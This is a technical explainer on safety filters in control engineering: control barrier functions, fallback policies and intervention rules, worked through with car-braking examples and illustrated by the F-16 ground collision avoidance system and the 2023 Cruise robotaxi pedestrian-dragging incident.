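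Engineers enforce the condition with a safety filter. If the proposed action satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on, and otherwise it substitutes the closest action that does. When the dynamics have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the rate dh/dt depends linearly on the action, so the filter has to solve this problem at each moment:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u ≥ −αh(x),

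where u_des is the proposed action. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and computers solve small ones very quickly. Ames and colleagues' 2017 paper mentions controllers of this type that ran between 200 and 1,000 times a second on walking robots and scale-model cars.

With a single constraint and no limits on the action, there is a formula for the solution. Let c = ∇h · g(x) and b = −αh(x) − ∇h · f(x), so that the constraint is c · u ≥ b. The filter leaves u_des unchanged if it satisfies this. If not, it applies

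u = u_des + (b − c · u_des)c/‖c‖².

The correction points along c, the direction that raises h fastest, and is just large enough to meet the constraint. Suppose the car is 40 m from the traffic at 20 m/s, α is 1, and the driver wants to accelerate at 2 m/s². Then c = −v/a = −2.5 and b = −15 + 20 = 5. The proposed action gives c · u_des = −5, which is 10 below b, so the correction is 10 × (−2.5)/6.25 = −4. The car therefore brakes at 2 m/s², the limit in the table.

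With more than one control, the filter can leave part of the requested control unchanged. For example, suppose a small robot can move at any velocity on a flat floor, and h is its distance from a wall. If the robot is 0.5 m from the wall and is commanded to move towards it at 1 m/s and along it at 1 m/s, a filter with α = 1 halves the speed towards the wall and doesn't change the speed along it.

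### How early should the filter act?

The choice of α does not affect which states count as safe, but it determines how quickly the car may use up its spare room. Suppose the driver wants to hold 20 m/s and the filter intervenes only as much as it must. With α = 0.5, the filter starts braking at a gap of 65 m, and the braking peaks at about 4.7 m/s². With α = 1, it starts at 45 m and peaks at about 6.5 m/s². With α = 2, it starts at 35 m and peaks at about 7.8 m/s², which leaves almost nothing in reserve if the road turns out to be wet.

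Critics who call these filters overcautious are often objecting to a low α. Raising α makes the filter more permissive, and at a very high value the filter acts only at the edge of the safe set, much like filters that wait until the last moment and then switch to a fallback. No value of α can make up for a badly chosen h. In *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, a tutorial on their own work, Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023) describe methods that adjust parameters such as α while the system is running.

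### When the brakes are too weak

The gap itself, h = p, is zero exactly when the car touches the traffic, but it fails as a barrier function because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the action. With α = 1, the condition becomes v ≤ p. At 20 m/s, every action, including full acceleration, satisfies this down to a gap of 20 m, and below 20 m no action does. The car needs 25 m to stop from that speed, so by then it is too late to brake.

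Because the action affects the gap only through the speed, it first appears in the second derivative of h, and engineers say that h has relative degree two. This is common in robotics, where most constraints concern positions and most motors produce forces. The standard remedy is a higher-order condition. It defines a second function

ψ = dh/dt + α₁h

and applies the barrier condition to ψ instead:

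dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ.

If ψ starts at zero or above, this keeps it there. Then dh/dt ≥ −α₁h, which keeps h at zero or above. For functions of higher relative degree, Garg and colleagues repeat the step until the action appears.

The method works well when the motors are strong enough. Ames and colleagues' 2019 overview describes a simulation in which the two-legged robot DURUS crosses stepping stones. The foot has to be on the stone only at the end of a step, but a barrier condition has to hold at every moment. The controller therefore keeps the moving foot inside one circle and outside another, placed so that any path between the circles ends on the stone. Both constraints concern the foot's position, so both need the higher-order form.

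For the car, ψ = α₁p − v, and the condition becomes

u ≤ α₁α₂p − (α₁ + α₂)v.

With both rates equal to 1, this condition is u ≤ p − 2v. At a gap of 25 m and a speed of 20 m/s, ψ is 5, so the method permits the state. But u can be at most 25 − 40 = −15 m/s², so the car would have to brake at 15 m/s² or more, almost twice what its brakes can deliver. The quadratic program therefore has no solution, although full braking would still stop the car just short of the traffic.

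In this example, a program that applied full braking would save the car anyway. With several controls, it may be hard to tell which action to substitute, and the proof no longer covers whatever the program does. To satisfy the condition from 20 m/s down to a stop, the car needs a gap of at least 33 m, and if the gap is exactly 33 m, it must brake fully straight away.

Choosing other rates does not remove the problem. The requirement ψ ≥ 0 means v ≤ α₁p, so its boundary is a straight line on the chart of gap against speed, while the kernel's edge is the curve v = 4√p. Close to the traffic, the line lies below the curve for any α₁. At a gap of 1 m, for example, the kernel includes speeds up to 4 m/s, but the line with α₁ = 1 allows only 1 m/s. A car that brakes fully from the edge of the kernel therefore violates the higher-order condition before it stops.

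A valid barrier function must account for the limits of the actuators (the brakes, motors and other parts that carry out commands) from the start. The term v²/(2a) in the car's h does this. In a 2017 paper, Ames and colleagues warn that their higher-order construction may fail when the action is limited, and they call the design of barrier functions for that case an open question.

### The cruise control study

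A 2014 study by Ames and colleagues simulates the effect of such a term. A 1,650 kg car starts at 20 m/s, 100 m behind another car that holds a speed of 13.9 m/s (50 km/h). The driver of the following car wants to travel at 24 m/s. The safety rule requires a distance in metres of at least half the following car's speed in km/h, which equals 1.8 times its speed in m/s. For comfort, the car should not accelerate or brake at more than 0.3 g, about 2.9 m/s².

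The controller solves one quadratic program for both speed and distance. The distance rule is a hard constraint, while the speed target is a soft one that the controller may miss, with a penalty, when the two conflict. In the first run, the barrier function is the distance minus 1.8v. The car speeds up towards 24 m/s, then slows to match the car ahead. It keeps the required distance throughout, but breaks the 0.3 g limit when accelerating and when braking.

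The second run adds the acceleration limits and a barrier function with a braking term:

h = D − 1.8v − (v − v₀)²/(2 × 0.3g),

where D is the distance and v₀ the speed of the car ahead. At 24 m/s, this requires a distance of about 61 m instead of 43 m. The car now starts braking earlier and stays within 0.3 g throughout. It also keeps more distance than it has to, because this function reserves the distance appropriate to the car's present speed even for the moment when it will have slowed down.

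Ames and colleagues' 2017 paper reduces this excess with a more complicated barrier function, which describes the largest safe set when rolling resistance and air drag are ignored. In the paper's simulation, the limit is 0.25 g, the car ahead varies its speed, and the controlled car starts 150 m behind it at 18 m/s. The more complicated function lets the car follow more closely than a simpler one does, and both respect every limit. The paper also applies barrier functions to lane keeping. A car may drift at most 0.9 m from the centre of its lane and accelerate sideways at no more than 0.3 g, so the barrier function subtracts the sideways stopping distance from the remaining room. On a simulated curved road at 27.7 m/s, the car stays within both limits.

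These studies show that the mathematics works when the model is accurate. They provide less evidence about real traffic, where the controller does not know exactly how much grip its car has or what the other driver intends.

### Where valid functions come from

If h is a valid control barrier function and is negative in every failure state, the states with h ≥ 0 form a safe set, so they lie inside the viability kernel. For the safety value function, such as the car's h, these states make up the whole kernel. Wherever the safety value function has a gradient, some action keeps it from decreasing, so it satisfies the barrier condition there for every α.

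Where the value function is too costly to compute, a barrier function can describe a smaller set. Ames and colleagues' 2019 overview gives a general recipe. Choose an evasive manoeuvre β, such as braking or swerving, and let h(x) be the smallest margin that would occur if the system carried it out from state x:

h(x) = minimum over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t)), when the system follows β from x.

Under mild conditions, h is a valid barrier function that respects the actuator limits, because the action given by β always satisfies the barrier condition. h never exceeds the safety value, and equals it if β is the best policy.

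A poor manoeuvre makes the filter too restrictive, and changing α cannot fix this. If the manoeuvre brakes the car at only 4 m/s², then h = p − v²/8, and the safe set at 20 m/s begins at 50 m instead of 25 m. At 60 m with α = 1, a filter based on this function makes the car brake at 2 m/s², while one based on full braking would not restrict it.

Simulating the manoeuvre is easy, but the filter also needs the gradient of h, which takes more computation as the number of variables grows. Another method searches for a polynomial that provably satisfies the condition, and the computation this takes also grows quickly with the number of variables. Researchers have since trained neural networks as barrier functions, including ones that act on a language model's hidden states, but it is hard to prove that a learned function is valid.

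Freire and Nicotra (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy*, still describe systematic design as an open problem. They note that engineers often settle for an unproven candidate function and tune it until it performs well, giving up the safety guarantee. Their method replaces the single backup manoeuvre with a family of manoeuvres, each of which brings the system to rest in a different state. The filter computes both an action and how to move the resting point. For a car, this would be like always having a planned stopping place and moving it forward as the road clears. Freire and Nicotra prove that the optimisation problem always has a solution, with actuator limits included in the constraints. They demonstrate the method on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart, which is a standard but small test.

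Another approach relaxes the requirement to stay in the set. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) points out that a system may only need to return regularly to a region, such as one where a robot can measure its position. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions*, use this idea to make safe sets easier to find, by allowing the system to leave a set as long as it can return within a time τ. The signed distance to the edge of such a set can then serve as a simple barrier function.

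The set must contain no state from which a failure within τ is unavoidable. Repeatedly returning to such a set does not guarantee safety, so Liu and Mallada's theorem, which states that every control that does this is safe, is too strong. Consider a robot next to a narrow ditch, with safe ground on both sides. Its state satisfies the requirement because it can avoid the ditch by standing still, but it could also drive through the ditch and be back in the set within τ. The trajectory that returns must avoid failure too, and a program that uses the method has to check this.

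One test of the method involves two aircraft flying at equal speed, one of which can turn to avoid the other. The problem has three state variables, and the program must find every state from which a collision is unavoidable. Its answer is compared with a Hamilton–Jacobi solution on a fine grid.

| Grid spacing | Doomed region found, Hamilton–Jacobi | Doomed region found, recurrent | Time, Hamilton–Jacobi | Time, recurrent |
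|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.111 | 51% | 100% | 0.02 s | 0.13 s |
| 0.370 | 90% | 100% | 0.19 s | 0.61 s |
| 0.123 | 95.3% | 100% | 2.33 s | 3.19 s |
| 0.041 | 100% (reference) | 100% | 83.73 s | 19.75 s |

On a coarse grid, the standard method labels many unsafe states as safe, while the recurrent method is conservative and rejects some safe states. A shorter τ reduces these false rejections but takes longer to compute. The test used only three variables, so it does not show whether the method scales to systems too large for a grid.

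### Several constraints at once

Two barrier functions can each be valid and still conflict. Suppose a car must brake at 2 m/s² or harder (u ≤ −2 m/s²) because of the traffic ahead, but no harder than 1 m/s² because a lorry is close behind. Many actions satisfy each constraint alone, but none satisfies both.

*Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (Squires, Odom and Kira, 2025) proves that two constraints can be combined if, in every state, a single action satisfies the conditions of both barrier functions. The smaller of the two functions is then itself a barrier function. One way to ensure that such an action always exists is to build all the functions around the same manoeuvre, which then satisfies all their conditions. Freire and Nicotra rely on the same property.

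Squires and colleagues apply this to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, which must keep its speed and pitch within limits and stay above a minimum altitude. The shared manoeuvre is to level the wings, hold the speed and raise the nose. The altitude function subtracts the height the aircraft would lose before it stopped descending, much as the car's function subtracts the braking distance.

Some of these constraints work only in combination. An aircraft at its minimum speed in a very steep climb may lose speed even at full thrust, so the speed limit alone does not give a valid barrier function. The pitch limit excludes such climbs, so the two limits together give a valid one.

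In their driving example, the car must keep a safe distance either from the vehicle ahead in its own lane or, while changing lanes, from the vehicles ahead in both lanes. Taking the larger of two functions expresses this "or", just as taking the smaller expresses "and". The proof assumes that the vehicles ahead stay in their lanes, never reverse and brake no harder than a known limit.

### Between two samples

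The proof that h stays positive assumes the condition holds at every instant, but a computer chooses an action and then holds it until the next step. Suppose the car is 39 m from the traffic at 20 m/s, with α = 2. Then h = 14 m and the acceleration limit is +3.2 m/s², so the filter allows full acceleration at 3 m/s². If the car holds this for half a second, it ends up 28.6 m from the traffic at 21.5 m/s. It now needs 28.9 m to stop, so it can't avoid a collision, even though the condition held when the filter checked it.

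One answer is to take short steps. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, calculate what this achieves for a robot that can take up any velocity at once. With steps of length Δt, they prove that after k steps

h(k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(0) − μ/(αΔt),

where μ is the largest error that comes from treating h as a straight line during one step. This error shrinks faster than Δt does, so the last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. Until then, h can fall slightly below zero, and a designer has to add a margin to cover this. Squires and colleagues mention an earlier simulation that had to run 200 times a second to avoid collisions.

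The other answer is to put the step into the condition and require

h(x(k+1)) ≥ ρh(x(k)), with ρ between 0 and 1.

This gives h(x(k)) ≥ ρ^k h(x(0)) exactly, at least at the moments when the computer acts. For the car at 39 m, no value of ρ would allow acceleration at 3 m/s², because h would become negative. But the new state can depend on the action in a complicated way, so the problem may no longer be a quadratic program and may take too long to solve exactly.

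Squires and colleagues face this difficulty with their aircraft, whose bank angle enters the equations through sines and cosines. They compare three shortcuts for when a learned policy proposes an unsafe action. The first uses a neural network to suggest a safe action close to the proposed one, then checks it. The second searches along the line between the proposed action and the known safe one. The third applies the known safe action, however different it is from the proposal.

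In simulations of the aircraft and the merging car, all three shortcuts led to no safety violations and performed about as well as the best learning methods without such overrides. Even the third was competitive, so finding the closest safe action may matter less than the usual formulation implies. The proof already implies that there will be no violations when the simulator follows the model, so their absence mainly confirms that the software is correct.

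### Safe but stuck

A barrier function guarantees that the system stays in the safe set, but not that it reaches its goal. If the small robot always heads straight for a goal directly behind a round pillar, the filter reduces its speed towards the pillar as it approaches. The robot has no sideways motion to carry it around the pillar, so it slows to a halt in front of it, even though each correction is the smallest possible. Ames and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that the controller may not reach its objective when the objective conflicts with the barrier.

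The filter gets stuck because it checks only the present moment. Garg and colleagues address this with a version that checks for possible future violations and adjusts the action earlier. A route planner that accounts for the pillar can also avoid the problem. A third option is to train the policy with the filter in place, so that it learns to propose actions the filter rarely has to change.

Yang and colleagues tested this last option with reinforcement learning. In their first experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal on a flat floor without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained it with a barrier filter, with a reward that penalised large corrections and violations of the barrier condition, with both, or with neither. The table shows how often it reached the goal in 1,000 random layouts.

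| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it and, without it, did worse than a policy with no safety training, presumably because it had never experienced the results of the unsafe actions it proposed. The safety reward accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is eight runs in a thousand and could easily be chance. The difference was clearer when the robot's motion was randomly disturbed, at 91.7% against 87.6%.

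Yang and colleagues then trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The barrier function for obstacles was the robot's distance to the nearest one, and for stairs it was the distance from the moving foot to the front of the next step. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed steps 0.3 m high. A policy trained without the barrier function stumbled on steps of that height.

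The hardware results are demonstrations rather than counted trials. The barrier functions assume the controller can directly set the velocity of the robot's body or foot, which ignores the inertia of a heavy machine that has to keep its balance. Without a filter at run time, nothing enforces the barrier condition. Even in the simple navigation test, the best policy failed in 7.3% of runs when Yang and colleagues switched the filter off.

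## What should happen when an action fails the safety check?

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the traffic is 30 m away, and the driver presses the accelerator. If a safety check rejects this action, the car is still moving, so a safety filter has to choose another acceleration for the next half second. A filter based on a control barrier function applies the closest acceleration that its condition permits. Other filters switch to full braking or simulate an escape before they decide, and one theorem covers all of these filters.

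### Monitor, fallback and intervention rule

Hsu and colleagues divide every safety filter into three parts: a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule. A task policy, which may be a person, a route planner or a neural network, proposes actions, and the monitor decides whether each one is acceptable. The fallback policy is a known way to keep the system safe, such as braking to a halt. The intervention rule determines what the system does when the monitor rejects an action. According to Pandya and colleagues, guardrails for language models usually contain only a monitor, so they don't specify how the system should continue after a rejection.

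Let S be the set of states from which the fallback avoids failure forever, whatever disturbances from D occur. The filter follows two rules:

- It lets an action through only if the next state will be in S under every disturbance in D.
- If it blocks an action, it applies the fallback's action instead.

The theorem states that a system that starts in S never fails, whatever the task policy proposes. The proof is by induction. Suppose the system is in S at step k. If the filter lets the proposed action through, the next state is in S by the first rule. If the filter blocks the action, the fallback acts. From any state in S, the fallback avoids failure forever under every disturbance, so it can still do so from the next state, which is therefore also in S. The system always stays in S, which contains no failures.

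The proof makes no assumptions about the task policy, so the safety guarantee depends on the fallback even if it never has to act. Similarly, a car's automatic brakes must be able to stop it even if a careful driver never triggers them.

Hsu and colleagues' own version allows the filter to replace a blocked action with any action the monitor approves, so it also covers control barrier functions. But their definitions restrict the filter only in states where the monitor approves the fallback. If an overcautious monitor rejects a fallback that would work, the definitions permit any action at all. The second rule above closes this gap. The rule also matters in practice because an optimisation program sometimes finds no solution. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines, lists a fallback for that case among the things a safety filter needs.

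The theorem also works when the system knows only part of its surroundings. Hsu and colleagues apply it to a robot in an unmapped building where nothing else moves. The filter allows an action only if the robot could still brake to a stop inside the space its sensors have already found to be empty. This space can only grow as the robot explores, so a stop that was safe remains safe. Similarly, a car that can see 40 m of empty road may travel at up to about 25 m/s if nothing can move into those 40 m.

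### The least restrictive filter

With the best possible fallback, S is the whole viability kernel, and the filter blocks only actions that could take the system out of the kernel. Hsu and colleagues call this filter perfect, or least restrictive, because no filter with the same guarantee can allow more actions.

This filter never changes the actions of a policy that keeps the system inside the kernel, so the best task policy behind the filter performs as well as the best safe policy without one. One team can then build the filter without knowing the task, while another builds the task policy without considering safety. A learning program can also experiment behind the filter without damaging the machine.

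This result applies to the best task policy. A policy that ignores the filter can do much worse, as happened with the robot that got stuck behind a pillar. Hsu and colleagues describe planners that take the filter into account and so trigger it less often. Engineers also have to use a weaker fallback, because computing the kernel usually takes too much computation.

### What a weak fallback costs

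If the fallback brakes at b m/s², S is the set of states with p ≥ v²/(2b). The table compares three fallbacks for a car that can brake at 8 m/s². The last column assumes a new decision every half second.

| Fallback braking | Gap needed at 20 m/s | Highest speed at a gap of 25 m | Smallest gap at which the car may accelerate at 3 m/s² from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 20 m/s | 39.3 m |
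| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 15.8 m/s | 56.6 m |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 14.1 m/s | 68.2 m |

With a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s², the filter cannot guarantee safety for a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from the traffic. Under the fallback, the car would hit the traffic at 10 m/s, although full braking would stop it with 5 m to spare. If the car starts in S, the filter avoids such states by slowing it earlier. A weak fallback therefore makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe. Bajcsy and Fisac stress that the theorem holds for any fallback, as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether it will work.

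The last column is based on a measure from *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), which compares three filters by the set of states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged. A filter with a larger set generally intervenes less often, though this also depends on which states the system visits.

Gentle braking can also be a deliberate precaution. If the tyres can deliver only 5 m/s² on a wet road, a filter designed for 8 m/s² will not start braking until the gap is 25 m, and the car will hit the traffic at about 12 m/s. A filter designed for 5 m/s² will stop the car in time.

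Giving a filter several backup manoeuvres can also make it less restrictive. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) points out that filters often interfere with safe behaviour because they judge it by whether one particular backup manoeuvre would still work. For example, a filter that relies on gentle braking may interfere with a driver about to move into an empty lane because the gap is already too short to brake gently. The paper's filter simulates several manoeuvres as well as the task policy's own plan, and can leave that plan alone if it is safe. The simulations cover a limited time, however, so guaranteeing safety indefinitely requires the plan to end in a state known to be safe.

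The fallback can be a neural network that nobody has proved safe. Hsu and colleagues describe methods that train one by reinforcement learning and check its escape by simulation before each action. If the network performs badly, the check fails more often, so the filter becomes more restrictive.

### Switching, correcting and simulating

The simplest intervention rule lets the task policy run until the last moment and then switches to the fallback. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most existing filters make this all-or-nothing decision.

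Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from the traffic ahead. The driver keeps requesting 3 m/s² of acceleration, and every half second the filter decides whether to apply full braking instead. The car accelerates to 23 m/s in the first second, then brakes fully for two seconds and slows to 7 m/s. It is now less than 9 m from the traffic, but another half second of acceleration would still be safe, so the filter allows it and the car speeds up to 8.5 m/s. The car then brakes fully again and stops 11 cm short of the traffic. The theorem holds throughout, but switching repeatedly between acceleration and full braking would make the ride very unpleasant for passengers.

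Hsu and colleagues call such rapid switching chatter. *Physical AI* therefore lists rules for returning control as a requirement for safe switching. If the filter in this example kept control until the car stopped, the car would brake once and stop 5.4 m short. According to the survey, safe switching also requires enough lead time for delays in sensing and switching.

Correcting the action gradually avoids the jolts. Control barrier functions are one way to do this, and blending the driving policy's command with a braking command is another. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes a filter that measures how much room a car would have left if it started braking now. When that room falls below a threshold, the filter blends the two commands in a fixed ratio. Braking harder, braking earlier and giving the braking command more weight all leave at least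 as much room.

However, a mixture of a safe and an unsafe action isn't necessarily safe. If a filter mixes the driver's 3 m/s² of acceleration equally with full braking, the car brakes at only 2.5 m/s² and needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s. Mixing steering actions can be worse, since averaging a left swerve and a right swerve around an obstacle steers the car straight into it. The monitor therefore has to check the action the system will actually take.

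A filter can monitor actions by simulating their outcomes, which engineers call a rollout, and can combine this with either kind of intervention. The basic version, model predictive shielding, simulates one step of the proposed action and then the fallback. It accepts the action if the simulated system reaches a known safe set, such as the parked states, without failing on the way.

If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from the traffic, and accelerates at 3 m/s² for half a second, it ends up 29.6 m away at 21.5 m/s. Full braking then takes 28.9 m, so the action passes. If road conditions could reduce braking by a fifth, the simulation has to cover that worst case, in which stopping takes 36.1 m, and the action fails. A simulation that is too short makes the filter more cautious. Braking to a stop from 21.5 m/s takes 2.7 seconds, so a two-second rollout ends with the car still moving,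 and the filter rejects the action. The two-second collision forecasts discussed earlier can instead miss later collisions, because they accept any plan that does not cause one within those two seconds.

### When is stopping safe?

Stopping is a valid fallback only if the halted state is itself safe and the system can reach it safely. A car parked off the road is usually safe, but one stopped in a motorway lane just after a bend may not be. A lorry travelling at 25 m/s, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², needs 100 m to stop. If the driver can see only 60 m ahead, the lorry cannot stop before it reaches the car. The hard shoulder would be safer, but the car may have to cross a busy lane to get there.

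An aircraft cannot halt in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying and, because fuel runs out, eventually land it. The same test, whether the fallback itself keeps the system safe, applies to a chatbot that refuses to answer and to a software agent that halts in the middle of a task.

When a self-driving car cannot continue, it should reach a stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that this name overstates the safety of the state, which only has to be stable and reduce the risk of a crash. A car needs more of its driving ability intact to reach a safer stopping place. For example, the robotaxi company Cruise planned different stops for different faults, according to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released. A car with moderately degraded performance would pull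 over at the side of the road. One that had partly lost its main driving system would slow gradually while steering out of places such as junctions, and one that had lost it completely would stop quickly in its lane.

### The F-16's last-moment rescue

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a safety filter with a long service record. The US Air Force began equipping F-16s with it in 2014 to prevent crashes in which a disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS*, a description by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, attributes 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

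The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it. In the terms used above, the monitor predicts the path, the fallback is the roll and pull-up, and the intervention rule is to switch to the fallback as late as possible.

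In one incident, a student pilot lost consciousness and the aircraft went into a dive of 55°. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, reports that the instructor called on the student three times to recover. The system took over at an altitude of 8,760 feet (2,670 m) and a speed of 652 knots (335 m/s), when the aircraft was losing roughly 300 m of height every second. The height lost in the recovery is the counterpart of the car's braking distance. If the pull curves the aircraft's path with an acceleration a, the path is part of a circle of radius v²/a, and the height lost from a dive at angle θ is

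(v²/a)(1 − cos θ).

Gravity offsets part of the 5g, which leaves about 40 m/s² to turn the aircraft. In a 55° dive at 335 m/s, the aircraft then loses about 1,200 m of altitude, plus whatever it loses while rolling level.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it, counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, and states that the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths. The two counts probably date from different times. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, but some cases leave little doubt. Popular Science reports two in which the system took over from unconscious pilots at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it.

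*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the designers ranked preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The FAA VAIL Project, which ranks its priorities in the same order, explains that such a system does nothing unless it is sure that the danger is real and that acting would help. The theorem instead requires the monitor to reject any action it cannot show to be safe. The F-16 system gives up the theorem's guarantee in exchange for very few false alarms, which makes sense because the pilot is usually competent and awake.

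### A robotaxi leaves a safe stop

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing against a signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) before stopping again.

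Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car's collision detector had classified the impact as a side collision, so the software called for the car to stop in the outermost lane. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge. A camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not identify them. The car finally stopped because her body caused a mismatch in the wheels' rotation that looked like a fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

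Keeping the car where it was would have been a better fallback than pulling over. The software represented lanes and the supposed direction of the impact, but not a person under the car, so it could not distinguish between two very different states. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 units, that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. It changed the software so that the car would have remained stationary in the same situation.

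It is less clear whether the first impact was avoidable. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid it even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman. Koopman points to data in the same analysis indicating that the car would have avoided contact if it had braked when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. She was then about 6.6 m ahead, and the car was moving at 8.2 m/s. With the running example's brakes, it would have needed 4.2 m to stop, so braking had to begin just under 0.3 seconds after she entered the lane at the latest. The car sent its first braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact.

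The California Department of Motor Vehicles halted Cruise's commercial service on two grounds in its *Order of Suspension* (2023). It judged the vehicles unsafe for public operation because they might not respond appropriately after hitting a pedestrian. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because the video Cruise showed officials ended when the vehicle first stopped, and the company did not mention that the vehicle then moved again.

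Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with officials. The firm concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video at its meetings on 3 October, but that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. It found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead them, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before those meetings.

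The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, later imposed a $1.5 million penalty because two written crash reports had left out the dragging. In a separate criminal case, the company admitted submitting a false report to influence the federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office.

### False alarms and late rescues

Suppose that p is the probability of a disaster if the filter does nothing, L is the loss that intervening would prevent, and C is the cost of intervening needlessly. Intervening is worthwhile on average if pL > (1 − p)C, or

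p > C/(C + L).

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up, then by this calculation the F-16 system should pull up whenever the probability of a crash exceeds about 0.1%.

But the formula leaves out how people respond to false alarms. The FAA VAIL Project warns that constant nuisance pull-ups could distract or disorient pilots, who may also switch the system off. If a very sensitive version caught 99% of impending crashes but pilots turned it off on half of their flights, it would prevent about 50% of crashes, while a less sensitive version that caught 90% and stayed on would prevent 90%. Lyons, Ho and colleagues also found that test pilots' trust in the F-16 system depended on the absence of nuisance activations.

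A better fallback reduces both kinds of error. At 20 m/s, a filter that can rely on braking at 8 m/s² can wait 0.75 seconds longer than one that relies on 5 m/s², which gives a driver who was going to brake anyway more time to do so. But if the filter waits until the last moment, 25 m from the traffic, and the brakes are 10% weaker than expected, the car hits the traffic at 6.3 m/s. The switching point should therefore lie inside S, by a margin that covers uncertainty about the brakes, the sensors and the delay.

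In Cruise's case, waiting would have had little downside. The car had already stopped before it began pulling over, and remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. Koopman argues that a brief wait for their help would have been justified despite public pressure to keep roads clear. He suggests criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have led to the design that moved the car so quickly.

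Needless stops can also cause physical harm. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 autonomous vehicles because their software could brake unexpectedly when another vehicle or a cyclist approached from behind, which increases the risk of a crash (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024).

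## What changes when people and other agents react?

A car that brakes hard to avoid one collision can cause another if the driver behind reacts too late. Whether the car's action is safe depends on how other people respond to it. A designer can account for this in the safety value function by treating other people's actions as disturbances, but the result then depends heavily on which reactions the designer considers possible.

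### A game against the worst reaction

With other agents present, the safety value function describes a game. The system chooses the policy that makes the smallest future margin as large as possible, and an imaginary opponent chooses the others' actions to make it as small as possible:

V(x) = max over the system's policies of the min over the others' policies of the min over k ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(k)).

The Isaacs equation computes this one step at a time:

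V(x) = max over u of min over d in D(x) of min{ℓ(x), V(f(x, u, d))}.

Here D(x) contains the actions that others might take in state x. If V(x) ≥ 0, some policy avoids failure whichever actions in D(x) the others take. Few drivers try to cause a crash, but a policy that is safe against one who does is also safe against any other driver whose actions lie in D(x).

In this equation, the system acts first and the opponent replies, and the order can matter. Suppose a robot and a person meet in a narrow corridor and each steps to one side. The margin is 1 m if they choose different sides and −1 m if they choose the same side. If the robot chooses first, the person's worst reply is to choose the same side, so the value is −1 m. If the person chooses first, the robot can take the other side, and the value is 1 m. Assuming that the opponent replies second is the cautious option, and it suits a system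 that notices other people's moves only after it has acted.

When one car follows another, the order makes no difference, because each driver's braking has a separate effect on the value. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The follower can brake at up to 8 m/s² and reacts without delay, while the leader may brake at up to b m/s². The follower needs 25 m to stop and the leader needs at least 200/b metres, so the follower needs a gap of 25 − 200/b metres, or no gap if this is negative.

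| Hardest braking by the leader | Leader's shortest stopping distance | Gap the follower needs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 0 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 5 m |
| stops dead | 0 m | 25 m |

The speeds and the follower's brakes are the same in every row, so whether a 10 m gap is safe depends only on the assumption about the leader. A half-second reaction delay would add 10 m to each gap.

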